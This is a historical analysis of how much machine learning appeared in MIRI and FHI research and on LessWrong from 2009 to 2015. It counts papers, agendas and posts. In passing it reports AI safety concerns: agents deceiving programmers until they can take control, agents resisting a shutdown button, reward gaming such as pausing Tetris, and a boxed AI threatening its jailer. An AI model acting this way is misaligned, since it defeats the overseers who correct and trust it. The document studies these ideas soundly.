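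The commenter replied with an example from the AI textbook that the guide had left out. Suppose a program has to find a route of six steps with ten options at each step. If it searches only forwards from the start, it may have to examine a million routes (10⁶). If it also searches backwards from the goal and the two searches meet in the middle, it examines only 2,000 (2 × 10³). The commenter argued that researchers should likewise work forwards from theory and backwards from designs that people can build, because pure theory might otherwise lead to a design that nobody can build. Soares thought the commenter had misunderstood the task. MIRI was not yet searching for designs, because nobody had defined precisely what a friendly system was, so there was no target to search for.

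Sotala joined the discussion with some sympathy for both sides. Shannon may not have used the programming tricks of the day, Sotala wrote, but must have known that chess is a board game in which two players take turns moving pieces. If Shannon had looked for a way to win any game, including football and tag, the result would probably have been useless. Sotala also imagined MIRI spending years on a theory of safety based on one formal model of rational choice, while practical AI research found the model flawed and replaced it with a better one. Researchers who ignored the practical work would not learn that the model had been replaced.

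Soares agreed that researchers needed to understand computation and logic, but thought modern AI was more like the assembly languages of the 1950s, the low-level code used to program early computers, than like the rules of chess. Soares added that MIRI had only three full-time researchers and could not try every approach, and that others, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, were exploring approaches that made more use of existing AI.

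The disagreement comes down to whether advanced AI would grow out of the machine learning of 2014 or use quite different methods, in which case the details of machine learning at the time would matter little. Nobody could prove either view then, but today's leading systems did grow out of machine learning, so Sotala's objection has held up better than Soares's reply.

The analogy has other weaknesses. Chess came with an exact definition of winning, and MIRI was still looking for an equivalent for its own problem. Shannon also worked on both theory and practice. His paper "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess" is mostly about practical approximations, such as a formula for scoring a position by the pieces left on the board, which is close to what the commenter was recommending. Another reader warned that idealising a problem can remove its substance, and described a friend at graduate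 school who drew up axioms for a physical theory and derived many useful properties from them. The friend's supervisor then showed that only a trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

Soares also has a point, since good foundations are not obvious in advance. MIRI's research agenda, published the following month, repeats the chess analogy and adds an 1836 essay in which Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's trees of moves completely refute this argument. They were also still in use in 2016, when the program that beat a champion at Go combined simulated lines of play with deep networks that had learned to judge positions.

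The two sides also disagreed about how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The commenter thought it could be as little as 5 to 20 years away. Soares was 95 per cent confident it was 5 to 150 years away, with a mean of about 50. This difference mattered because starting from foundations makes much more sense with 50 years to go than with 10.

During the exchange, Soares said he had studied modern AI theory from textbooks other than the one the commenter recommended. He therefore knew a subject that his guide left out, so a reading list is not enough to establish what MIRI's staff knew.

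### The 2014 agenda, topic by topic

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014 as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". It edited the agenda in June 2015 and again in July 2016, when it renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). This third version covers six topics. The opening sentence of the first version, which the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduced on the day of release, differs from that of the third, so some of the wording quoted here may date from 2016.

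The first topic, realistic world-models, is abstract-learner content because it concerns an idealised kind of learning. It starts from a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964 and Hutter later extended to create AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI are both outside the world they learn about, whereas a real AI runs on hardware inside its world. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what ideal learning means for such an agent. They mentioned reinforcement learning only to warn that punishing an agent for tampering with its reward would teach it to deceive its programmers until it could take control.

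The second topic, decision theory, involves no learning. Its main example is an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that reasons in the standard way treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it, even though the copy is certain to do whatever the agent does. The agenda's question is how an agent should reason about actions it will not take. One group of researchers had written a working program in which players read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will too. Those players rely on proofs and learn nothing from experience.

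The third topic is logical uncertainty, which Garrabrant and colleagues studied in their paper on Benford's law. A reasoner that refines its estimates when it lacks the time to work out the answer is learning in a sense, so a generous reader could count this as abstract-learner content, but the agenda treats it as a question about logic.

The fourth topic, which has no ML content, is Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. It is the problem of how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict. The obstacle comes from Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on formal proof therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same way.

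The fifth topic, error tolerance, is about AI that lets its programmers correct it. One problem is how to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it an incentive to press the button itself or prevent others from pressing it. Learning comes up only in passing, in a single remark that an agent able to learn values by observation would still resist changes to the way it learns them.

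The last topic, value specification, is the closest to machine learning. Its section summarises Soares's paper on value learning, including how a learner could notice gaps in its training examples and infer what its operators want. Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning a good start on inferring what operators want. The section takes up less than two of the agenda's 11 pages of text, whereas the first four topics and their introduction take up about half.

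The agenda sets out 14 technical problems across the six topics. Four of them, or five on a generous count, concern learning in some form (29 to 36 per cent). None is about an existing ML method, although the two questions about learning values come close. By comparison, 10 to 15 per cent of MIRI's articles from 2012 to 2015 concerned learning. One possible explanation for the gap is that problems and articles are different units. A simpler one is that value specification was a low priority in 2015, as MIRI (2016) said in a strategy update. The best progress that year was on learning by agents embedded in their world and on logical uncertainty.

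The agenda drew little on ML research. Of the 56 works it cites, only one is a conventional ML paper, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's on inverse reinforcement learning. A broader count would add a 2002 experiment with a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. The goal was a circuit that produces a regular signal, but the program arrived at one that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein used the experiment to illustrate how a search for solutions can exploit things its designers never considered, and they returned to it twice.

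Soares and Fallenstein wanted the agenda to cover problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for safety, and that nobody could safely leave to a later AI. They considered program verification "absolutely crucial" for reliable software but left it out because many people already worked on it. The same rule would exclude most of machine learning, even if they thought it was important.

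MIRI also accepted that methods nobody properly understood might be enough to produce a superintelligence, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then make it safe. The low share of machine learning in the agenda therefore did not depend on a belief that machine learning would fail. The preference for theory continued after this period. A later MIRI web page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, describes an equation for general intelligence as more desirable for safety than "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge". The weak point in this reasoning is that companies might build a poorly understood system anyway, and a theory of better-understood designs would then be of limited help.

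### Machine learning returns to the guide

The general AI textbook returned to Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* soon after the argument on LessWrong, near the bottom of the list, but machine learning took longer to appear. The version now online lists statistics, machine learning and AI among the basics. For machine learning, it recommends Andrew Ng's online course and a more theoretical textbook.

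This version has no exact date. Its entry on statistics refers to MIRI's machine learning agenda, which did not exist before 2016, and a note from September 2016 directs readers to that agenda for research directions the guide does not cover. *Beginning Machine Learning* (2018) was written by someone who took Ng's course on the guide's recommendation and was in the fifth week of it on 6 March 2018, so the course must have been back in the guide by about the beginning of February that year. The course most likely returned in 2016, when MIRI had a new reason to want recruits who knew machine learning. Soares could have restored it earlier, if he added the machine learning entry before the one on statistics, but there is no evidence that he did. In this version, he still describes the research as much more like pure mathematics than practical machine learning.

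### The 2016 agenda and a new name for the old one

On 4 May 2016, about three and a half years after the image-recognition result, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of the next year or more on a programme about machine learning. It said recent progress in deep learning suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be "very powerful and general". MIRI now wanted to know what would follow if techniques similar to those in use at the time led to general AI.

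The agenda itself, by Taylor and colleagues, followed in July. Like the 2014 agenda, it covers the problem of how a learner can notice that its training examples leave a question open. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein gave this problem a short passage and cited no ML research on it. Taylor and colleagues discussed about 20 works on it from the ML literature and explained what each approach could and could not do.

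One of these approaches is KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible given the examples so far. It classifies a new case only if all of them agree, and otherwise it asks a person. In Taylor and colleagues' version of the tank story, the training photographs show American tanks on cloudy days and Soviet tanks on sunny ones, so the labels could depend on either the type of tank or the brightness. These two hypotheses disagree about a bright picture of an American tank, so the learner asks, and the answer eliminates one of them. Under certain conditions, the learner makes no serious mistakes and asks only a limited number of questions. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and that the guarantees required one hypothesis to be correct. They suggested extending the method to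 richer sets, such as neural networks.

The new agenda was still theoretical. MIRI's August strategy update described the agenda's aim as developing formal models and theoretical tools, on the assumption that future systems would resemble present ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published that summer, put more emphasis on experiments with existing systems. About half of MIRI's eight topics have a clear predecessor in its 2014 agenda, mostly under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had arguably raised some of the questions about learning systems by 2014, but it had not yet connected them to the research on such systems.

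On 15 July 2016, MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda from "Aligning Superintelligence" to "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from the new one. In announcing the new agenda, MIRI wrote that its research so far had concentrated on the problems of the 2014 agenda, particularly on formalising ideal reasoning for agents that have limited resources, reason about themselves and are part of their environment. It called the older agenda more "agnostic" about when and how advanced AI would arrive, and thought the new one would help more if such AI came fairly soon and developed fairly directly from current machine learning.

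These descriptions are MIRI's own, written when it had no obvious reason to play down its earlier interest in machine learning, and they support the critics' factual claims. MIRI was moving half its team to machine learning, so it had presumably been giving the field much less than half of its effort before. It also listed a closer connection to mainstream AI among the new programme's advantages, since its recent work on logical uncertainty and game theory had offered ML researchers less to collaborate on.

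## FHI's publications to 2015

The publication record of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is messier than MIRI's because its general list includes reprints, books by outsiders and papers that staff wrote before they joined. The numbered technical reports are a better place to start, since FHI issued them itself. FHI's *Archived Papers* page has 13 of them from 2008 to 2015.

| Subject | Technical reports | Main ML content |
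|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*; *Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risk*; *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*; *Allocating Risk Mitigation across Time*; *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* | None |
| Anthropics, game theory and survival | *Anthropics*; *Nash Equilibrium of Identical Agents*; *Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* | None |
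| Brain emulation | *Whole Brain Emulation* | None |
| AI | *Utility Indifference*; *Machine Intelligence Survey*; *Racing to the Precipice* | None |
| AI | *MDL Intelligence Distillation* | Abstract learner |

None of the 13 reports has direct machine learning content. One report is about an abstract learner, which is 8 per cent of the set and 25 per cent of the four reports on AI. A second list by the Future of Humanity Institute omits two of the 13 reports and adds a 2014 working paper on brain emulation, for a total of 12. It also has only one report on learning.

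*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of people at a conference that FHI held in January 2011. Of the 35 who replied, eight worked in AI or robotics and another eight in computer science or engineering. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050. When asked to choose a description of the first such system, eight respondents chose a close copy of a brain, twelve chose a design inspired by biology, and twelve chose something completely artificial. Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask whether the system would learn its abilities or have them programmed in.

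Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. Eight of the 24 answers involved brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software), and seven of those named an animal. One answer, an understanding of how to build "general, flexible representations across many natural domains", was close to what deep learning later achieved. The only existing system in the survey was IBM's Watson, which was about to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson used machine learning, but the survey covered only its chance of winning, so this could at most be called a passing mention of machine learning.

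*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, reports that the conference speakers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, a new company that would soon be a leader in deep learning. FHI was therefore in contact with people building learning systems about three years before machine learning became the main subject of any of its papers.

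### Drexler's minimal learner

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) came closer to machine learning. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, imagined that AI systems had begun to improve themselves before anyone understood how they worked or how to control them, and he wanted a safer way to use them.

Developers first have the AI rewrite itself to be as small as possible, measured by minimum description length (MDL), while keeping its ability to learn. This removes stored knowledge. A vocabulary, for example, takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach again, so a minimal learner would not keep one. It also could not work out a language's vocabulary by reasoning alone. Developers then train separate copies on one speciality each, such as aircraft design, and withhold material on politics or anything else the copy does not need. They can restart a copy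 from a saved state after each task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge.

About half a page of Drexler's 17-page report deals with existing machine learning. He noted that deep learning already separates the ability to learn from knowledge. The description of a network can be "surprisingly compact", while training on gigabytes of data produces megabytes of numbers that nobody can interpret. This is accurate, but the learner in the rest of the report is hypothetical, so the report counts as abstract-learner content.

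Drexler, who was at FHI, described research on the risks of superintelligent agents as "by nature abstract and long-term", with little practical advice for AI developers of the day. This supports the critics, but he also wrote that risk researchers and AI developers already had substantial contact, which supports the defenders.

### Cleaning the general list

The Future of Humanity Institute's general publication list has 230 entries dated 2015 or earlier. On a generous reading, fifteen could count as direct machine learning content, but only three of them remain after cleaning.

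| Step | Entries left | Direct ML (generous count) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list to the end of 2015 | 230 | 15 | 6.5% |
| Remove 39 works from before 2005 | 191 | 8 | 4.2% |
| Remove 14 duplicates and reprints | 177 | 8 | 4.5% |
| Remove 14 works with no FHI author | 163 | 8 | 4.9% |
| Remove 7 works that staff wrote elsewhere | 156 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Remove 5 works on jobs and cities by Carl Frey and colleagues | 151 | 3 | 2.0% |
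| Add 2 missing technical reports | 153 | 3 | 2.0% |

Sandberg's early papers make the biggest difference. Eight of the 15 present models of how networks of neurons store memories, such as "A Bayesian attractor network with incremental learning" (2002). These networks learn, but Sandberg and his co-authors built them to explain the brain. Seven of the eight papers predate FHI. The other is from 2005, and Sandberg joined in January 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

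Three more are by Owain Evans, who later worked at FHI. One is a 2009 paper on inferring whether an agent is trying to help or hinder another. The second, *Learning Structured Preferences* (2010), by Evans, Leon Bergen and Joshua Tenenbaum, is about inferring people's preferences from their choices. The third, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), is Evans's doctoral thesis on the same theme, written in the department of linguistics and philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The thesis is the hardest to justify excluding, because Evans continued this work at Oxford. Including it would raise the final share from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent.

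Removing duplicates and outsiders' works raises the share slightly, because none of them is about machine learning. One of Bostrom's papers on artificial minds appears three times, and several of the outsiders' works are books with a chapter by someone from FHI. The cleaned total still includes 20 works by Robin Hanson, an economist who was an FHI research associate rather than salaried staff. Without them, the three machine learning papers would be 2.3 per cent of 133 works. Some other authors' joining dates are unclear, so a stricter count might exclude a few more works.

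The list also has gaps, mostly in the early years. According to Sandberg's history, FHI produced 88 papers, chapters and books between November 2005 and July 2007, not counting reprints or translations. The general list has only 69 entries for all of 2005, 2006 and 2007. FHI published very little on AI in those years, so the true ML share of its total output is probably below 2 per cent.

### Was the automation study FHI work?

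*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Frey and Michael Osborne, is the best-known work on the list that used machine learning. Frey and Osborne, with help from ML researchers, labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether a computer could do them. They trained a classifier on these examples, using features such as how much originality or dexterity each job required, and applied it to 702 occupations. They estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

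There is a reasonable case for calling the study FHI work. It came out of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011. Sandberg describes the programme as an FHI project, and the programme's £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 as FHI's second major round of funding. FHI also listed the study among its publications.

However, Osborne worked in Oxford's engineering department, and the research continued in a separate programme on technology and employment. The study is also about the labour market and uses machine learning as a tool, so under a strict count it would not have direct ML content even if it belonged to FHI. FHI is best described as having helped to make the study possible, but the study is weak evidence of what the people writing about AI risk were working on.

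Restoring the study and the four related works would raise the generous count of direct ML content from 3 of 153 to 4 of 158, or from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. Among works on AI, the share would rise more, from 3 of 32 to 4 of 33 (9 to 12 per cent).

### What FHI wrote about

The table gives the main subject of each of the 153 works in the cleaned list.

| Subject | 2005–2009 | 2010–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
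| Human enhancement and life extension | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| AI | 1 | 31 | 32 |
| Catastrophic risk and extraterrestrial life | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| Ethics and health policy | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Anthropic reasoning and the simulation argument | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Prediction markets | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Brain emulation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 86 | 67 | 153 |

AI went from 1 of 86 works in the first period to 31 of 67 in the second, while human enhancement almost disappeared. Some works could go under more than one heading, but the change is far too large to result from how they were sorted.

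Funding explains some of the early pattern. FHI's first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was a study of human enhancement funded by the European Union. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Members had discussed the dangers of AI for years without making them a core part of their academic research. That changed after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI grew too large for it. In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety.

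Machine learning's share of all FHI output therefore reflects what funders would pay for as well as what FHI's researchers thought about AI. This is another reason to prefer the share among FHI's AI works.

### The three strongest papers

All three papers that could count as direct ML content are from 2014 or 2015. The clearest example, Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* (2015), is about a standard problem in reinforcement learning, how an agent can work out the value of one way of behaving while it behaves in another.

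Suppose an agent is evaluating a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, while following a different policy ρ. It runs through the same task many times and records the total reward from each run, or episode. Some sequences of actions are more common under ρ than under π, so the agent weights each episode. To calculate the weight, it divides the probability of each choice under π by its probability under ρ, then multiplies the results together. If π would make a choice half the time and ρ makes it a tenth of the time, that choice contributes a factor of 5. With a fixed ρ that tries everything π might do, the weighted average of the rewards approaches the correct value for π.

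Armstrong proved that the method can fail when ρ changes from one episode to the next, even if the agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often. In the counterexample, one choice loses 1 point and another loses 3. The policy π makes each choice half the time, so its correct value is −2. The agent chooses the 1-point loss less and less often, with a probability of 1 in 2*n* log *n* on the *n*th episode, and an episode where it does so gets a weight of *n* log *n*. If this happens on episode 1,000, the weight is about 6,900, while the 999 earlier episodes might have a combined weight of only about 500, so the estimate jumps to roughly −1.1. Such jumps keep happening, so the estimate never settles on −2.

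Armstrong also proved that the method works if the agent abandons π slowly enough, for example by following π at each step of episode *n* with independent probability 1/log *n*. The paper has no experiments and doesn't mention superintelligence. It is ordinary ML theory, and the best counterexample to the critics that either institute produced.

The second paper is *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, which Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote for a 2015 workshop at NIPS, one of the main ML conferences. Their companion paper, *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (2016), describes the same line of work in more detail. It starts from the usual way of inferring what people want, in which a program gives each possible set of preferences a probability and updates the probabilities after seeing what a person does. This method assumes that people's choices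 are close to the best available, but people have false beliefs, plan badly and give in to temptation.

For example, suppose a woman walks past an open noodle bar to a café that closed last week, and a program starts with even odds on which she prefers. If it assumes that she knows everything, the walk makes no sense whichever she prefers. It might give the walk a 1 per cent chance in both cases, so the odds stay even. If it allows a 50 per cent chance that she hasn't heard about the closure, the walk becomes about 50 times more likely if she prefers the café than if she prefers the noodle bar. The program then calculates a 98 per cent chance that she prefers the café.

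Evans and colleagues built models of such mistakes into the algorithm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, people in their experiments also explained others' behaviour by false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and reached conclusions about preferences similar to the model's. The workshop paper has direct ML content because its subject is a method for learning from data. The companion paper does too, but it appeared in February 2016, just after the cut-off.

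Dewey's "Reinforcement learning and the reward engineering principle" (2014) is harder to classify. Dewey argued that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the intended behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. For instance, a simple cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can do little except clean, whereas a more capable one might cover its camera. The paper could generously be counted as direct ML content, since its main subject, reinforcement learning, is a real method, but a strict reader would call it abstract-learner content because its argument is about how future agents will behave.

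The paper appeared at AAAI's 2014 symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, which had little to do with mainstream machine learning. Only one of the nine other papers has "learning" in its title. But Dewey's term "reward engineering" later spread to work on practical methods. *Reward engineering*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses it for techniques in which one learning system provides the goal for another. One example is a generative adversarial model, where a network learns to produce realistic samples by fooling a second network trained to detect fakes.

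### *Superintelligence*

These papers had few readers compared with FHI's most famous work, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and introduced many people to AI risk. By a rough estimate, machine learning takes up 10 to 15 of its 260 or so pages of main text, or about 5 per cent.

Most of that is in the opening chapter, which covers neural networks and other learning methods as part of the history of AI, then reviews what AI systems could do at the time. In a later chapter on how to give an AI good values, Bostrom briefly considers reinforcement learning and rejects it for much the same reason as Dewey had in 2011. A longer discussion of agents that learn their values draws on Dewey's proposal from that year. Counting that discussion as machine learning would bring the share of the book to perhaps 8 to 10 per cent.

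Under a strict count, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mentions machine learning only in passing, though a generous reader could count it as abstract-learner content. Its main argument does not depend on how anyone builds the AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review essay also called *Superintelligence*, summarised it as a claim that advanced AI could be a major existential risk and that governments should regulate it heavily. The defence that the method of building AI does not matter works better for this argument than for Bostrom's advice on giving an AI good values, which depends on how the AI learns.

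*Superintelligence* is one of 153 works, but it probably received more attention from readers than everything else FHI published on AI before 2016. If so, its ML share is a better guide to what the public learned from FHI than a count of titles.

### The share of FHI's output

As in the table for MIRI, each range runs from the strict count to the generous one.

| Works that count as ML | All 153 works | 32 AI works |
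|---|---|---|
| Direct content only | 2–3 (1–2%) | 2–3 (6–9%) |
| Direct and abstract-learner | 5–6 (3–4%) | 5–6 (16–19%) |
| Direct, abstract-learner and passing mention | at least 7–8 (5%) | at least 7–8 (22–25%) |

The second row adds Drexler's report and Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), about agents that might manipulate how they learn their values. The generous count also adds *Superintelligence*. The AI total excludes the four works on brain emulation, but including them would lower the figures in the right-hand column by at most three points.

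Machine learning was a small part of FHI's output, as the critics say, even within its writing on AI. From 2012 to 2015, 7 to 10 per cent of FHI's 29 AI works had direct ML content, somewhat more than the 0 to 5 per cent of MIRI's articles in the comparable period. Two of FHI's cases are clear, while all of MIRI's are debatable. However, the numbers are so small that one or two papers account for most of the gap.

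Sixteen of the 32 AI works date from before 2014, and none of those is mainly about learning, whether by real or ideal systems. Five or six of the 16 from 2014 and 2015 are, including four of the seven from 2015. This looks like a real change of direction, about two years after the image-recognition result of 2012. Sandberg admits that machine learning's progress in the 2010s was surprising "even to field insiders". He also recalls that FHI members began to publish at AI conferences partly because AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety.

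### Overlap with MIRI

Eight papers appear on both institutes' lists. Seven are about AI, including "Corrigibility", "Racing to the Precipice" and "Why We Need Friendly AI", and the eighth is about selecting embryos. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* has a MIRI cover with Bostrom's FHI affiliation underneath. None of the eight is mainly about machine learning, so they lower the ML share of both lists. If all eight are counted only as MIRI's, the share of FHI's AI works with direct or abstract-learner content rises from 16–19 to 20–24 per cent.

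Armstrong gave both FHI and MIRI as affiliations on his reinforcement learning paper, but the paper is missing from MIRI's list. Adding it would give MIRI its first clear case of direct ML content, 1 of 85 articles.

MIRI and FHI together published 105 different works on AI by the end of 2015. Between 2 and 6 of these (2 to 6 per cent) have direct ML content, and 13 to 18 (12 to 17 per cent) are about learning of some kind, real or idealised.

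## What LessWrong posts were about, 2009 to 2015

Most LessWrong posts were about how to think clearly and live well, and very few were about machine learning, although Yudkowsky started the forum partly to find and train people for AI safety research. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had made less progress on that research than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required.

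### How many posts there were

LessWrong lists its old posts 50 to a page, and October 2014 runs to a third page, so more than 100 posts appeared that month. In 2014 a member charted the site's activity in *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion* and found that the number of posts had been falling since 2011, although the trend over the latest year was less clear. If October 2014 was a typical month and earlier months were at least as busy, LessWrong published at least 4,600 posts between January 2011 and October 2014. This is a cautious minimum for 2009 to 2015, because it leaves out 2009, 2010 and 2015.

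Many of these posts were notices rather than essays. The third page of posts for October 2014, for example, includes notices of meetups in Sydney, Bath, Portland and London. Even if half of all posts were such notices, at least 2,300 others would remain.

The archive also has older material, because the site opened with Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias. The main collection of his essays, most of them from that blog, has about 400 posts, according to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post by the site's current team.

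### Nine posts in seven years

In April 2025, LessWrong's *Machine Learning (ML)* tag page listed nine posts from 2009 to 2015 and seven older ones from Overcoming Bias.

| Year | Posts with the ML tag | Comments on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 (Overcoming Bias) | 7 | 519 |
| 2009 | 2 | 41 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 2 | 25 |
| 2012 | 0 | 0 |
| 2013 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 1 | 18 |
| 2015 | 4 | 265 |
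| 2009–2015 | 9 | 349 |

Nine posts out of at least 4,600 is at most 0.2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if half the posts were notices and are excluded. Adding the seven older posts and the 400 essays gives 16 out of 5,000, or 0.3 per cent.

The years with no posts on machine learning include 2012, when a deep learning system won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and 2013. MIRI's list has no machine learning papers from 2013 or 2014, and FHI published nothing mainly about machine learning before 2014, so LessWrong, MIRI and FHI all seem to have taken at least two years to respond to the 2012 result.

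Under a strict reading, four of the nine posts have direct ML content. Three of those link to other people's work: an interview with Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory; a program that played the computer game *Civilization II* better after reading the manual; and a deep learning system that matched people on verbal IQ tests. The fourth, Armstrong's "Examples of AI's behaving badly" (2015), is a short list of systems that met their stated goal in a way nobody wanted. One program paused Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose. Another earned rewards for riding a bicycle towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

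Four more posts are borderline. A 2011 post by Scott Alexander explained neural networks as a theory of the human mind. A 2014 post used machine learning to predict who would like whom at speed-dating events, so machine learning was its tool rather than its subject, as in Frey and Osborne's study of jobs. The other two are the first post in Sotala's series on concepts and a long essay about the brain by Jacob Cannell. The ninth post, from 2009, describes people's personalities in machine learning terms, which is a passing mention at most.

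### Why the tag misses posts

LessWrong's users added most of the tags years after the posts appeared, and did so unevenly. The tag for individual meetups, for example, has only 46 posts across all years, although at least four meetup notices appeared in October 2014 alone.

The ML tag would also understate how much of the present forum is about machine learning. In August 2026 LessWrong had 20,017 posts under AI and 674 under machine learning, a ratio of about 3 per cent. That is implausibly low, given that almost all leading AI systems now come from machine learning. People who write about ML now tend to use narrower tags, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network (1,493 posts), or language models (1,240).

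Some early posts may also be tagged reinforcement learning (249 posts) or inverse reinforcement learning (48). If a tenth of these dated from 2009 to 2015, they would add about 30 posts, and the share of all posts would still be below 1 per cent. A tenth is a generous assumption, since only about 1 per cent of posts with the ML tag date from those years. The exact figure is unreliable, but it would take dozens of overlooked posts to change the conclusion.

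Some discussion had also left the site. Traffic was in general decline from early 2012, according to *LessWrong analytics February 2009 to January 2017*. A commenter on *The Decline of Discussion* explained that prominent members had moved to their own blogs, social media and private mailing lists, or had become busy with organisations such as MIRI. They may have discussed deep learning elsewhere, so its absence from the forum in 2012 and 2013 is weaker evidence of their views than it would have been in 2010.

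For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected papers and forum posts about AI alignment and used software to group similar texts. Because they left out posts on other subjects, such as exercise or charity, their method can show how alignment writing divides into subjects, but not what share of LessWrong it made up.

### The most popular posts of 2010 and 2014

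Classifying a year's highest-scored posts doesn't rely on tags. The first page of LessWrong's 2010 archive has 50 posts, and judging mainly by their titles, only one is clearly about AI. In Armstrong's "The AI in a box boxes you", an imprisoned AI threatens to create and torture simulated copies of its jailer unless the jailer lets it out. The post has no ML content. Two other posts explain Bayesian reasoning, but they are about how people should think, so they get no label. The rest cover subjects such as excuses, procrastination, charity, social manners and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. Yudkowsky's "Normal Cryonics" drew 964 comments, nearly three times as many as the nine posts tagged ML combined.

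LessWrong's 2014 archive has more about AI. Four of its top 50 posts concern AI directly, and three more are about the institutions, including one about a job as Bostrom's assistant and one asking for donations to FHI. None has direct ML content. One of the four, Rob Bensinger's "Bridge Collapse", is abstract-learner content. It discusses a problem that is also in MIRI's agenda, which is that an ideal learner such as AIXI does not model itself as part of its environment. Readers in 2014 gave higher scores to posts on longevity, productivity, exercise and how to be more caring.

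People can still vote on old posts, so these scores mix opinion at the time with later opinion. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, a list by riceissa whose latest entry is from December 2018, shows lower scores for three of Yudkowsky's 2010 posts than the archive does. "Undiscriminating Skepticism" has 99 points in the list and 137 in the archive, "Logical Rudeness" has 71 and 108, and "Normal Cryonics" has 65 and 102. Later readers were more interested in AI, so if their votes have affected the rankings, they have probably moved early AI posts up. The 2014 page also includes at least four essays, none about machine learning, that Alexander first published on the blog *Slate Star Codex* and that LessWrong imported later.

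Across the two years, 5 to 8 of the 100 posts were about AI or its institutions. At the same rate, the site's minimum of 4,600 posts would include roughly 230 to 370 on AI. The four to eight tagged posts with direct ML content would then be about 1 to 3 per cent of the AI posts, compared with 0 to 4 per cent of MIRI's articles and 6 to 9 per cent of FHI's AI works. This estimate is very rough, because popular posts may not resemble the rest and the tag misses some ML posts. It suggests that LessWrong's share was closer to MIRI's than to FHI's, and that the forum's wide range of subjects does not fully explain its low share of ML.

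The choice of years also affects the result. Cannell's essay on the brain came out in 2015 and has 201 points, which would have placed it tenth in 2014. A sample from 2015 would probably have contained at least one post that could reasonably be counted as ML content.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky wrote all seven of the older posts, four of them between 11 and 17 November 2008. In LessWrong's first six years, all contributors together wrote only five posts with the tag. Yudkowsky was therefore willing to discuss machine learning, despite the scepticism about neural networks that Collier criticised.

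In "The 'Outside the Box' Box" (2007), he complained that people with no background in AI kept proposing neural networks as a revolutionary idea, decades after researchers first tried them. He pointed out that general intelligence had still not arrived. The post has 94 points, more than any of the other six.

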